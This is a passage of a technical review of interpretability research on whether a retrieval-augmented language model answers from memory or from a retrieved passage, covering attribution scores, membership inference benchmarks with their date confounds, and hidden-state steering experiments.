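This suggests that a model may copy the word from the passage even when it has the answer in memory. But memory may still have influenced which statement the model copied from. The true statement also comes first in the prompt printed in the paper, so its position may explain some of the preference for it. The experiment also included a contradiction, so it doesn't show what happens when every passage agrees.

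### Wrong answers despite a correct passage

Later studies tried to measure the two routes with scores. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, wanted to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that a correct passage contradicts or doesn't support. They ran Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people had marked such errors, and defined two scores for each generated token.

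The external context score is meant to measure how much the model uses the document. For each attention head, it averages the last-layer hidden states of the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the last-layer hidden state of the generated token, so it is high if the head attends to text that resembles what the model is writing.

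The parametric knowledge score is meant to measure how much the model uses its memory. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities computed from the hidden state before a feed-forward layer and those computed from the hidden state after it. A high score means that the layer changed the prediction a lot.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. Late feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores on the hallucinated responses. But attention alone was a poor guide to whether a response was truthful, because the model had attended to the right part of the document in 77.5% of the hallucinations that Sun and colleagues examined.

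Combining the two scores gave an AUC of 0.746 for detecting hallucinations on RAGTruth, compared with 0.729 for the best competing method on the same model. On Llama-3-8B, the AUCs were 0.752 and 0.709. These improvements are modest. Hallucination detection is easier to define than finding an answer's source, because people can label a contradiction by reading.

The scores would probably mislead in the agreeing case. If the model recalls "Paris" while a head attends to "Paris" in the passage, the two hidden states should be similar and the context score high, even if the head contributed nothing to the answer. The knowledge score has the opposite problem. Suppose a feed-forward layer multiplies the odds of "Paris" by 20 (an invented figure), and treat all other words as a single alternative:

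| Probability of "Paris" before the layer | Probability after | Parametric knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.896 | 0.29 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.02 bits |

The layer promotes "Paris" equally strongly in both cases, but the score is about 15 times lower if copying has already made "Paris" likely. The score therefore barely detects recall that follows copying.

Sun and colleagues also found that truthful responses the model could have given without the document had higher context scores and lower knowledge scores than the hallucinations. But this compares right answers with wrong ones. Testing whether the scores reflect an answer's source would require comparing right answers that the model already knew with right answers that it didn't.

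*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the share of a feed-forward layer's neurons that have an activation above zero. In layers 20 to 29 of Llama-3-8B's 32, this share was higher for "unfaithful" answers than for "faithful" ones. The paper concludes that overactivity in these layers makes the model override the document.

How they built the two groups casts doubt on this reading. They asked the model each question several times without a document and kept its most frequent answer. Two other models then judged whether that answer conflicted with a retrieved passage. Conflicting answers counted as unfaithful (about 7,300 cases) and the rest as faithful (about 24,300). As described, both groups consist of answers from memory, and the faithful ones are those that matched the document. The higher activation may therefore indicate conflict, or a wrong or uncertain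 memory, rather than memory in general. A detector based on it could fail to flag answers from memory that match the document, which are the ones that make up the attribution blind spot.

Huang and colleagues also suppressed these layers and found that the unfaithful answers became less likely. They compared this only with the unaltered model, so the effect may not be specific to these layers. Sun and colleagues used a better control, making the same changes to neighbouring components. They disturbed 32 copying heads and amplified five late feed-forward layers tenfold, and each change made truthful responses less likely than its control did. Amplifying a layer tenfold shows how it can affect an answer, but its effect in an ordinary run may differ.

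The studies also disagree about late feed-forward layers, which hardly mattered in GPT-2 XL but seem important in the Llama models. The difference may come from the models, or from comparing one-word capitals with long responses. It may also come from the knowledge score, which counts any change a layer makes to the prediction, even to grammar or style, as stored knowledge.

### How far a passage moves the hidden state

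*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) compares whole hidden states in larger and newer models (Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B). Yeh and Li recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt when it included a relevant document, a distracting one on a similar topic, a random one, or none. They called a question easy if the model could answer it without a document, so an easy question with a relevant document is the case where memory and the document agree.

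Random documents moved the hidden state the most and relevant documents the least. Random documents had this large effect mainly because the models were about to decline to answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Gemma declined 97.6% of the easy questions when given a random document. The base version of Gemma, without the later training to follow instructions, declined only 3.8%, and its hidden states hardly moved.

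With a relevant document, the model's final hidden state stayed close to its state without any document. Yeh and Li take this to mean that the document mostly confirms what the model knows. They also found that models gave their answers higher probabilities when they had a relevant document. In Llama4, the states with and without the document were far apart in early layers and converged after about layer 35, which Yeh and Li attribute to the growing influence of memory.

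There is a simpler explanation for the convergence on easy questions. The last layers prepare the next word, so if the model is about to write "Paris" in both runs, the final states should be similar even if it copied the word in one run and recalled it in the other.

A document can strongly influence the answer even when the hidden states shift little. The hard questions are, by definition, those Gemma got wrong without a document. With a relevant one, it answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly, although the hidden states had again moved only slightly. Yeh and Li rely largely on principal component analysis, which plots vectors along the directions in which they vary most. Here the largest variation seems to be between answering and declining, so the plots may hide smaller differences that determine which answer the model gives.

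When a method compares runs with and without a document, the overall distance between the two hidden states can reflect relevance, refusal or the next word. A detector therefore needs a direction that depends on whether the answer came from memory or the document, and it probably needs to use a layer before the two runs converge.

### How the model comes to cite a passage

The components that produce an answer may not be the ones that produce its citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the components that produce citations in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a document containing the answer, such as a sentence naming Kampala as the capital of Uganda, and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

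They then copied internal states from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured whether the model preferred to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop:

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Each term is the bracket's score minus the full stop's score. A result of 1 means the copied state fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means it had no effect.

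Copying the internal state at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. That state apparently encodes that the same name occurred in the document. No single component controls the citation, but some are necessary. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation effect, whereas restoring any single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

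The hidden state at the answer word was not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss infer that a shallow matching process can produce the citation in parallel with the answer. Their best evidence is that strengthening the citation components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly changed whether the answers were correct. But they acknowledge that they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't rule out that the two processes share components.

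The documents in this experiment either agreed with the true answer or were irrelevant. The experiment doesn't distinguish a relevant document that the model used from one it ignored. Matching names is also a reasonable way to follow an instruction to cite relevant documents.

In ATLAS, the name of the subject also seemed to trigger copying. If the same match triggers both copying and citing in Llama, citations may accompany real use of the document more often than the word "shallow" suggests. To find out, researchers would have to trace both processes in the same runs, on questions the model can answer from memory and on questions it can't.

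## Does the trajectory signal show that the model was trained on the document?

Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM) is meant to detect whether a model was trained on a document. In their May paper, Yu and colleagues ran nine models with and without a Wikipedia passage in the prompt. The differences between the hidden states of the two runs, taken layer by layer, form a trajectory. At each layer, Yu and colleagues computed the Latent Trajectory Shift (LTS), which is how far the passage moves the hidden state along one fitted direction. A classifier trained on these numbers separated passages presumed to be in the training data from those presumed not to be, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95. But the two groups also differed in date, and another classifier that uses only word counts, without running any of the models, separates them at least as well. In October, Yu and colleagues tested models whose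 training data is public, and LTS did no better than guessing.

### Testing for membership

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers use it to look for copyrighted books, private records and leaked test questions in training data that developers don't disclose.

A typical method gives each text a score and calls the text a member if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so a low loss hints at membership. However, a standard legal notice has a low loss even in a model that never saw that copy, because the wording is so predictable. One method corrects for this by subtracting the loss of a second model:

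f(x) = L(x; tested model) − L(x; reference model)

Hypothetical losses of 2.0 and 2.6 would give a score of −0.6, so the tested model may have been trained on the passage. Another method, Min-K% Prob, uses only the least likely tokens.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five such methods on Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection with a separate test portion not used for training. On Wikipedia pages, the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model were between 0.516 and 0.579. Only computer code gave AUCs above 0.6.

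Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Developers usually run a language model through its training data only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Documents also share a lot of text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia pages also occurred in the training portion. Some of the same methods had looked much better on a benchmark called WikiMIA, but they attribute that success to a difference in date between the benchmark's members and non-members.

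### What WikiMIA's labels measure

WikiMIA, a benchmark Shi and others built in 2023, uses dates instead of a developer's records to judge whether a model was trained on a page. A page that existed before the training is probably in the training data (a member), while a page about a later event can't be (a non-member). Yu and colleagues used 125 members and 125 non-members, each a passage of 128 tokens. They state that the members date from before 20 March 2017 and the non-members from after 1 February 2018. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, put the boundaries at 1 January 2017 and 1 January 2023, and note that the benchmark suits models trained between those dates.

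The models in the May paper came out in 2024, and their developers had almost certainly collected Wikipedia pages written since 2018. If the non-members date from 2018 onward, many of them were probably in the training data too. Even if they date from 2023 onward, some may have been. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the exposure their labels indicate is likely but unverified.

The text alone, by contrast, separates the groups almost perfectly. Das and colleagues built "blind attacks", which never query a model. One finds every date in a passage and classifies the passage as a member if the latest is before 2023. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this attack found 52.3% of the members, while the best published method with access to a model found 43.2%. A second attack learned which words were typical of each group from 80% of the passages, then classified the rest and found 94.7% of the members.

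In October, Yu and colleagues ran a similar word-count classifier on the 250 passages they had used in May. Its AUC was 0.965, slightly above the best of the nine CRM scores and well above their average of 0.836.

This means that the WikiMIA scores can't show that LTS was measuring exposure, though it doesn't prove that LTS was measuring dates. The hidden state at the end of the prompt depends on the text the model has just processed, and LTS records part of the change the passage caused. A passage that mentions the pandemic will change that state differently from one written in 2015. A classifier could learn this difference even if the model had been trained on both passages or on neither.

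Choosing closer dates reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Das and colleagues looked at a benchmark that compares scientific papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label from one conference's paper template. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a blind attack found 2.7% of the members, compared with 2.5% for the best method that used a model. Both figures are very low, but the method that used the model had no advantage.

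### The May paper's defence

Yu and colleagues ran several controls to check whether something other than exposure explained their scores. The most demanding one controlled for topic by pairing each member with its most similar non-member. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector that reflects its meaning. The matching raised average similarity from 0.32 for random pairs to 0.51. The AUC for LTS changed by −0.004 on Qwen2.5-14B, +0.020 on Mistral-7B and −0.058 on Llama-3.1-8B. The length of the hidden-state difference, which ignores direction, was less robust to the matching, and its AUC on Mistral fell from 0.929 to 0.580.

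That is decent evidence that LTS didn't depend mainly on the two groups covering different subjects, although their subjects could still differ somewhat at a similarity of 0.51. Matching by topic also doesn't match dates, so the closest non-member to a page about a 2014 election might well be about a 2023 election.

Yu and colleagues also shuffled the labels ten times and retrained the classifier. The AUC fell to 0.50 ± 0.05, so the classifier wasn't finding patterns in arbitrary labels. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to date as well as to exposure, so a detector that responded only to dates would also pass this test. Across four wordings of the prompt, the AUC had a standard deviation below 0.02, but a date-only detector would pass this test too, because the passage stays the same.

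As another control, Yu and colleagues tested whether running the model with and without the document adds anything. They trained a classifier on a static embedding, the model's final hidden state after reading the document alone. Its mean AUC was 0.762, compared with 0.836 for CRM. CRM did better on all seven Mistral and Qwen models and worse on both Llama models. The paired runs therefore seem to capture more of the difference between the groups, at least in some models, but that difference could still be the date. The static classifier may also have been a weak baseline, since it was trained on only 250 passages, each represented by thousands of numbers.

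The strongest results came from BookMIA, a benchmark of short book extracts. LTS had AUCs of 0.844 to 0.967 when three models continued the extracts, and 0.959 to 0.980 when they answered a question about them. Yu and colleagues describe the members as books from Books3, a collection that developers have used for training, and the non-members as books outside it. They argue that these results rule out an effect specific to WikiMIA's dates.

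But Das and colleagues report that BookMIA's non-members are books first published in or after 2023, so it has the same flaw. Their word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.914 on BookMIA. The AUC was still 0.803 when no author appeared in both the training and test extracts, which prevented the classifier from relying on the names of recurring characters. BookMIA does show that the effect isn't limited to Wikipedia pages, but like the other controls, it doesn't remove the difference in date between members and non-members.

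### The chance result on MIMIR

LTS failed on a third benchmark, MIMIR, with AUCs between 0.485 and 0.552. In one appendix to the May paper, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, saying that its members come from the Pile and its non-members from Wikipedia and patents, so membership is mixed up with document type. But in another appendix, they describe both groups as Wikipedia articles, with the members in the Pile's training data and the non-members held out of it.

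The second description is correct. Duan and colleagues built MIMIR by taking members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion, separately for each source. The Pile's creators had already removed test documents that also occurred in the training portion, and Duan and colleagues removed further duplicates.

The first explanation wouldn't account for the result even if the description were correct. If one group came from Wikipedia and the other from patents, a detector should separate them more easily, because the texts would differ in obvious ways. We would expect a chance result if the groups had similar topics, styles and dates. LTS therefore did well on the two benchmarks whose groups differ in date and failed on the one whose groups do not.

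MIMIR also doesn't establish that LTS can't detect exposure at all. Its labels are accurate for models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia, but Yu and colleagues used it on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The developers of those models don't publish their training data, which probably included most of Wikipedia, including the Pile's test pages. If so, the models were trained on both groups, and there was no difference in exposure to find.

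Text shared between members and non-members could also have contributed to the chance result. MIMIR comes in three versions, which differ in how much text the two groups may share. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that more sharing makes the groups harder to distinguish.

### Models with known training data

A fair test requires models with known training data and two groups of documents that differ only in whether the model was trained on them. CheckMIABench, which Wang and others published in 2026, meets both requirements by using the order in which Pythia saw its training data. Pythia's developers shuffled the Pile before training, and the order is public. The benchmark's members are documents that came before training step 97,000, and its non-members are documents that came after it. Researchers test the copy of the model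 saved at that step. Because the order was random, neither group should be older than the other or different in style.

Yu and colleagues used 3,994 of these documents and five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs for LTS were between 0.505 and 0.510, and every 95% interval included 0.5. The word-count classifier scored 0.491, so the shortcut that had worked so well on WikiMIA did not work here. Scores based on the model's loss were also close to chance, between 0.478 and 0.505.

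The length of the hidden-state difference gave less consistent results, with AUCs from 0.473 to 0.526. Three of the five intervals excluded 0.5, two of them above it and one below. An AUC below 0.5 means the pattern the classifier learned was reversed in the test documents, so noise seems a more likely explanation than a real trace of training.

The second test used OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. It is the only model with verified exposure that is about as large as the smaller models in the May paper. On 500 members and 500 non-members, LTS had an AUC of 0.508, with an interval of 0.482 to 0.534.

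| Benchmark | Main difference between the groups | AUC of LTS | AUC of a word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Date of the page | 0.708–0.951 | 0.965 |
| BookMIA | Date of publication | 0.844–0.980 | 0.914 |
| MIMIR, Wikipedia pages | Training or test portion of the Pile | 0.485–0.552 | – |
| CheckMIABench, Pythia | Before or after one training step | 0.505–0.510 | 0.491 |
| OLMo 2 | Verified exposure | 0.508 | – |

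Yu and colleagues have accepted much of this criticism. The October paper keeps the WikiMIA results only in an appendix, as a "discovery screen", and warns that the labels can encode words and dates. But Meta, Mistral and Alibaba haven't published their training data, so nobody can rerun the test with verified labels on the models that produced the original scores. Exposure to the documents during training may have contributed to those scores, along with dates, and there is currently no way to find out how much.

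### Why a failure to detect isn't proof of absence

If a test's interval includes 0.5, the test found no effect, but it may have been too weak to detect one that exists. The 1,000 documents in the OLMo test came in 100 groups from related sources, which Yu and colleagues compared as 50 pairs, so they provided much less independent evidence than their number suggests. They calculate that the test had 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect, only if the true AUC was 0.570. By the usual approximation, it would have missed a true AUC of 0.55 about half the time.

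The reported interval is narrower than the power calculation implies. An interval of ±0.026 would normally correspond to 80% power at an AUC of about 0.537, so either the interval is too narrow or the power calculation is too cautious. It is safer to assume the interval is too narrow.

The Pythia test was more precise. The upper limits of its intervals range from 0.516 to 0.524, which allows for a slight effect of exposure but nothing close to the May paper's average of 0.836. On these models, LTS is useless for judging whether a single document was in the training data.

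Larger models could give different results. Duan and colleagues found that the AUC of the reference-model method on Wikipedia pages rose from 0.504 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.579 for the largest. They also found that membership inference improved steadily with more passes through the training data and got worse when developers had removed duplicates. CheckMIABench uses a version of the Pile without duplicates, so Pythia was probably trained on most of the members only once. Since models mainly memorize facts that recur often, the test covers a weak form of exposure, probably not the one that matters most in retrieval-augmented generation.

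A trace that is too faint to detect in one document may also add up over many. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference does work on large language models, but only when it combines evidence from multiple documents. Suppose that LTS has a true AUC of 0.51 for one document, and that its scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in both groups. If n independent documents are either all members or all non-members, the AUC of their average score is

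AUC(n) = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(0.51))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It would take about 1,100 documents to reach an AUC of 0.8. A publisher might be able to use this to find out whether a developer had trained on its archive, but someone checking a single answer has only a handful of passages.

### From exposure to use

Even a perfect detector of whether a document was in a model's training data wouldn't show where an answer came from, because the model can recall one answer and copy another with the same document in its prompt. Given a Wikipedia page about France, for example, a model might recall the capital but copy the population of a small town. The detector would output "member" both times. If a system retrieved only from Wikipedia, the detector would output "member" for almost every passage, and its AUC for separating recalled answers from copied ones would be about 0.5.

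Yu and colleagues call membership in the training data a necessary but insufficient condition for source attribution. For any particular document, it isn't necessary, because a model may know the facts on a new page from older pages. Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the words in documents that a model had trained on. Existing methods then classified these documents as non-members with high confidence, often higher than for documents the model had never seen. Such a method could therefore classify a retrieved page as new because it differs slightly from the copy in the training data, although the model would still know the facts on it.

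## Can internal states predict or change which source a model follows?

In their October paper, Yu and colleagues also studied which answer a model gives when a passage contradicts its memory, a choice they could observe directly. They tested whether hidden states predict this choice and whether altering them changes it. The size of the change in the hidden state predicted the choice very well but worked poorly for changing it. The direction that LTS uses was less predictive but more effective at changing the choice. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments, and the published figures contain regularities that are hard to explain.

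### An earlier probe

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, had already tried to predict which source a model would follow from its internal states. They had four models complete sentences such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of" and recorded the answers. They then put a false statement before the same sentence, for example that Elvis was a citizen of Japan. They chose false answers to which the model gave very low probabilities, so it was very unlikely to produce them from memory.

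A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Tighidet and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the model would repeat the false answer or keep its own. They trained on some kinds of fact and tested on others, with equal numbers of both outcomes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best probe used activations from layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B at the last token before the answer, and was right 87% of the time.

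At that position the model is about to write its answer, so the probe may have detected a choice the model had already made. But probes also did better than chance at the false word, before the model had reached the second sentence. They may have detected how well the model had learned the subject, because models kept their own answers more often for subjects that occur frequently in the Pile. As a control, Tighidet and colleagues trained a probe on the first token of the prompt. It did no better than chance, but the first token of a long name contains little information about whose name it is.

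The accuracy also varied with the random selection of examples, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points. Tighidet and colleagues describe their results as correlations and note that these results don't cover cases where the context and the model's memory agree.

### Pairs of passages

Yu and colleagues first ask the model each question without a passage and keep the question only if the model gives the expected answer, A. For each remaining question, they write a congruent passage that supports A and a conflict passage that supports a false answer, B. The passages differ only in the answer phrase, so one might name Paris and the other Rome. Because both prompts end with the same words, any difference between the hidden states at the last token must come from the edited phrase.

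The first set of questions comes from NQSwap, which builds on the edited passages of Longpre and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B, when given the conflict passage, gave the passage's answer to 75 of 120 questions, the remembered answer to 37, and neither answer to 8. When given the congruent passage, it gave the shared answer to 119.

Yu and colleagues also varied the passage on 113 of these questions to check that the model was responding to its content:

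| Passage in the prompt | Remembered answer | Passage's false answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Conflict | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| Conflict, paraphrased | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
| Conflict, words shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated, same length | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Evidence for both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |

Paraphrasing the passage made little difference, but shuffling its words halved its influence. When the prompt supported both answers, the model mostly gave the remembered one, as GPT-2 XL did in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Oddly, the model gave the false answer to 7.1% of the questions when the passage was unrelated and presumably didn't mention that answer.

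Counting answers misses changes too small to alter the model's choice, so Yu and colleagues also use a source margin. Like Farahani and Johansson's, it is the score of B minus the score of A, but each log probability is averaged over the answer's tokens. Suppose that after reading the Rome passage, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Rome" 0.40 (invented figures, with one token per answer). The margin is log(0.40 / 0.60), or −0.41. It is negative when the model favours memory and positive when it favours the passage.

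### Which measurements predict the choice?

For each question, Yu and colleagues subtracted the hidden state in the congruent run from the hidden state in the conflict run. Magnitude is the length of this difference, and LTS is its signed length along PC1, the first principal component, which is the direction along which such differences vary most. They fitted PC1 on other questions without using the model's choices. A supervised version of LTS also learned from those choices. They compared these measures with ContextCite and the answer margin, which compares the model's scores for the two answers.

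On the 112 NQSwap questions with a clear choice, LTS had an AUC of 0.593, which supervision raised to 0.626. Magnitude, ContextCite and the answer margin had AUCs of 0.960, 0.868 and 0.992, respectively.

The answer margin's result is almost circular, because a model that gives "Rome" the higher score will normally write "Rome". Magnitude may have a similar advantage, because Yu and colleagues measure the hidden state just before the answer begins, when it may partly reflect the next word, as in Yeh and Li's experiments. If so, the two runs would differ more when the conflict passage had made the model switch to "Rome". Magnitude may therefore reflect the model's choice rather than what led to it.

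The second test used ConflictQA, a larger set on which the models followed the passage about 94% of the time. Llama gave the passage's answer to 734 of 779 questions, the remembered answer to 43 and neither to two. Qwen2.5-7B gave the passage's answer to 576 questions and the remembered answer to 41. Remembered answers may be similarly rare in practice. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that models rarely keep a remembered answer when a real document contradicts it, although they do so more often if that wrong answer also appears somewhere in the document.

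With so few memory answers, even a high AUC allows many false alarms. LTS had an AUC of 0.859 on Llama, but it ranked an average of about 103 contextual answers above each of the 43 memory answers.

Average precision accounts for this. The answers are ranked from most to least likely to be from memory. For each answer that really is from memory, we take the share of memory answers among all those ranked up to and including it, and average precision is the mean of these shares. If the only two memory answers are ranked first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. Random ranking gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of memory answers in the set, which is 0.055 for Llama and 0.066 for Qwen.

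| Score | Llama, AUC | Llama, average precision | Qwen, AUC | Qwen, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | 0.859 | 0.311 | 0.903 | 0.716 |
| Supervised LTS | 0.880 | 0.415 | 0.912 | 0.631 |
| Magnitude | 0.978 | 0.741 | 0.975 | 0.702 |
| Answer margin | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.937 |

Magnitude was clearly better than LTS on Llama, but on Qwen the two had almost the same average precision despite different AUCs. LTS probably ranked many of Qwen's memory answers near the top and a few far down, which lowers AUC more than average precision. With only 41 memory answers, the intervals are wide (0.586 to 0.828 for LTS), so the similarity in average precision may not mean much.

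None of these hidden-state scores would help an operator much, because they require a second passage that contradicts the first, and ordinary retrieval doesn't supply one. An operator could create one by editing the retrieved passage, as Abbas and colleagues do. But once the model has processed the edited prompt, it needs only a few more tokens to write the answer, which shows directly which source the model followed.

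### Pushing the hidden state

To change the model's choice, Yu and colleagues leave the conflict prompt as it is and add a vector to the hidden state:

h̃ = h + d · a · v

The vector v has length 1 and lies along PC1, pointing from the conflict runs towards the congruent ones. The number a is the typical distance between the two runs along v in the training questions. The dose d sets how far to push, with positive values pushing towards the remembered answer and negative values towards the passage's answer. If a is 3 and d is −1 (invented figures), the hidden state moves 3 units towards the conflict side. Yu and colleagues apply this update at the last token of the prompt, in every layer of the early, middle or late third of the model. They choose all the settings using other questions, so the update uses no information about the answers to the current question.

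Any large enough update might change an answer, so they compared updates of equal size. They used 110 NQSwap questions on which Llama had given its remembered answer even though the passage contradicted it.

| Update | Shift in source margin | Choices flipped | Congruent answers kept | Answers kept without a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed PC1 | 0.412 | 24 | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Signed magnitude | 0.365 | 18 | 78.4% | 71.2% |
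| Candidate gradient | 0.185 | 12 | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Random direction | 0.008 | 0 | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| Unsigned magnitude | 0.005 | 0 | 70.1% | 65.0% |

The magnitude updates are "radial", which presumably means they change the hidden state's length but not its direction. The signed version takes its sign from LTS. The candidate gradient is the direction that most directly raises B's score relative to A's, averaged over the training questions.

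A shift of 0.412 multiplies the odds of "Rome" against "Paris" by about 1.5, just enough to flip the model's choice in the invented example above, where it gave "Paris" 0.60 and "Rome" 0.40. If it had given "Paris" 0.90, the same shift would have left "Paris" well ahead. Strong initial preferences like this may be why 86 of the 110 choices didn't change. OLMo 2 flipped more often, in 215 of 500 such cases, with a similar shift of 0.392.

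Yu and colleagues emphasise that unsigned magnitude, which predicts well, flipped no answers. But this failure was almost guaranteed, because an update with no sign does not favour either answer. Signed magnitude is a fairer comparison, and it moved the margin nearly as far as PC1 did. PC1's main advantage was that it had milder side effects. After the signed magnitude update, the model lost more than a fifth of the answers on which the passage and its memory agreed.

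The candidate gradient is used to test whether PC1 merely pushes the model towards a particular answer. In a separate comparison on NQSwap, its effect in Llama's late layers was 0.391, about 0.04 below that of PC1. The gap was about 0.25 in the middle layers, and between 0.21 and 0.28 in both groups of layers on questions from ConflictQA. PC1 therefore seems less tied to the questions used to fit it than the candidate gradient is. However, the candidate gradient is an average over many pairs of answers, and a gradient computed separately for each question might do better.

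### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

As an invented example, suppose a passage that conflicts with the model's memory moves the hidden state by 10 units when the model follows the passage and by 3 units when it doesn't. In both cases, the movement along one direction, common to all questions, is 2 units, and the rest depends on the particular words, such as "Paris" and "Rome". The total size of the movement then predicts every choice correctly, but the movement along the common direction doesn't help predict any. To change the model's choice on a new question, however, a researcher needs to know which way to push the hidden state, and the size of the movement doesn't show that. If the common direction raises the score of whatever the passage states, the researcher can add more of it to any hidden state.

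A measurement can also predict a choice because it results from that choice. If the hidden state's magnitude is large because the model has already selected "Rome", increasing the magnitude won't make the model more likely to write "Rome".

Prediction can still help with control in other ways. *REAL* (2025) trained a detector on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, then intervened in the layers where the AUC was above 88%. This considerably improved the model's accuracy on NQSwap. The layers included layer 5, which is in the early third, where Yu and colleagues found no effect, though *REAL* used a different kind of steering vector. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2025) found a subspace of a fine-tuned model's hidden state that controls whether the model follows context or prior knowledge. The same subspace also worked in versions of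 the model without that fine-tuning. Models that separated the two kinds of answer more distinctly in this subspace also performed better, so prediction and control were linked in that study. The split that Yu and colleagues report is between two particular measurements and may not hold for others.

It is also unclear what PC1 represents. In the congruent run, the model's memory and the passage both give Paris as the answer, so the direction from conflict to congruent may represent agreement between the two sources. Pushing a model towards agreement could make it give the remembered answer without specifically increasing its use of memory. Yu and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism that selects the source.

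### Depth, other models and longer answers

The update worked only in the middle and late layers. When it pushed Llama towards memory, the shift was 0.018 in the early third of the layers, 0.314 in the middle third and 0.413 in the late third. The figures were similar for Qwen and for pushing towards the passage. Jin and colleagues also found that attention in the middle and late layers determines the outcome of a conflict between memory and the passage.

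Yu and colleagues also steered sentiment, format and language to test whether late layers are more sensitive to any kind of steering. Unlike source steering, these had more effect in early layers. The effect of sentiment steering, for example, fell from 0.382 in the early layers to 0.061 in the late ones. That rules out general sensitivity, but there may be a more ordinary explanation than a special mechanism for sources. Steering just before the answer begins can directly change which of two words comes next, whereas sentiment and format develop over a whole response.

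A direction fitted on NQSwap worked about as well on ConflictQA, with shifts of 0.386 to 0.412 in Llama, Qwen and Mistral. A direction fitted on ConflictQA also worked on NQSwap. Yu and colleagues then moved the direction between models. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 numbers and Qwen's have 3,584, so they gave both models the same 500 prompts and computed a map that aligns one set of states with the other. In Llama, Qwen's converted direction had 83.0% of the effect of Llama's own, and in Qwen, Llama's converted direction had 84.5% of the effect of Qwen's own. With random maps or the wrong layers, the converted directions had practically no effect.

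All of these tests used short answers. In the one test with longer answers, OLMo 2 wrote paragraphs answering 200 questions with conflicting passages, and 197 were usable in every condition. Yu and colleagues split each paragraph into about four claims and checked which source supported each claim.

| Steering | Claims supported by the passage | Claims supported by memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 85.0% |
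| Towards the passage | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Towards memory | 4.2% | 93.3% |

The share of unsupported claims stayed at about 1%, so steering didn't lead the model to invent more. Without steering (first row), the model took most of its claims from memory, which is surprising because Llama and Qwen didn't do so in their short answers. The paper doesn't explain this. Because the model already relied mostly on memory, steering had plenty of room to increase its use of the passage but hardly any to reduce it.

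### Regularities in the published figures

The appendices are unusually detailed, and some of the figures in them are hard to reconcile with ordinary measurement. The 95% intervals for the margin shifts extend about 0.048 on either side of the estimate for samples of both 110 and 1,000 questions. If the questions were independent, the larger sample's interval should be about a third as wide. Yu and colleagues compute the intervals from groups of related questions, but the number of groups ranges from 20 to 100, so the widths should still differ by a factor of about two. In another set of tests, the half-width is 0.081 for both 120 questions on Llama and 87 on Qwen.

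On the same 120 Llama questions, the interval for the candidate gradient's shift has a half-width of about 0.001, and the interval for the gap between that shift and PC1's is almost as narrow. PC1's shift is the sum of that shift and the gap, so if both intervals are right, its interval must be narrow too. But its reported half-width is 0.081.

Yu and colleagues also report the share of questions on which PC1 did better than each alternative. This share is 0.875 (equivalent to 105 of 120 questions) in all 24 comparisons on Llama and 0.874 (76 of 87) in all 24 on Qwen, even in the early layers, where PC1 had almost no advantage on average. Dividing each average advantage by the standardised effect reported beside it gives a standard deviation of about 0.48 for both models and every group of layers.

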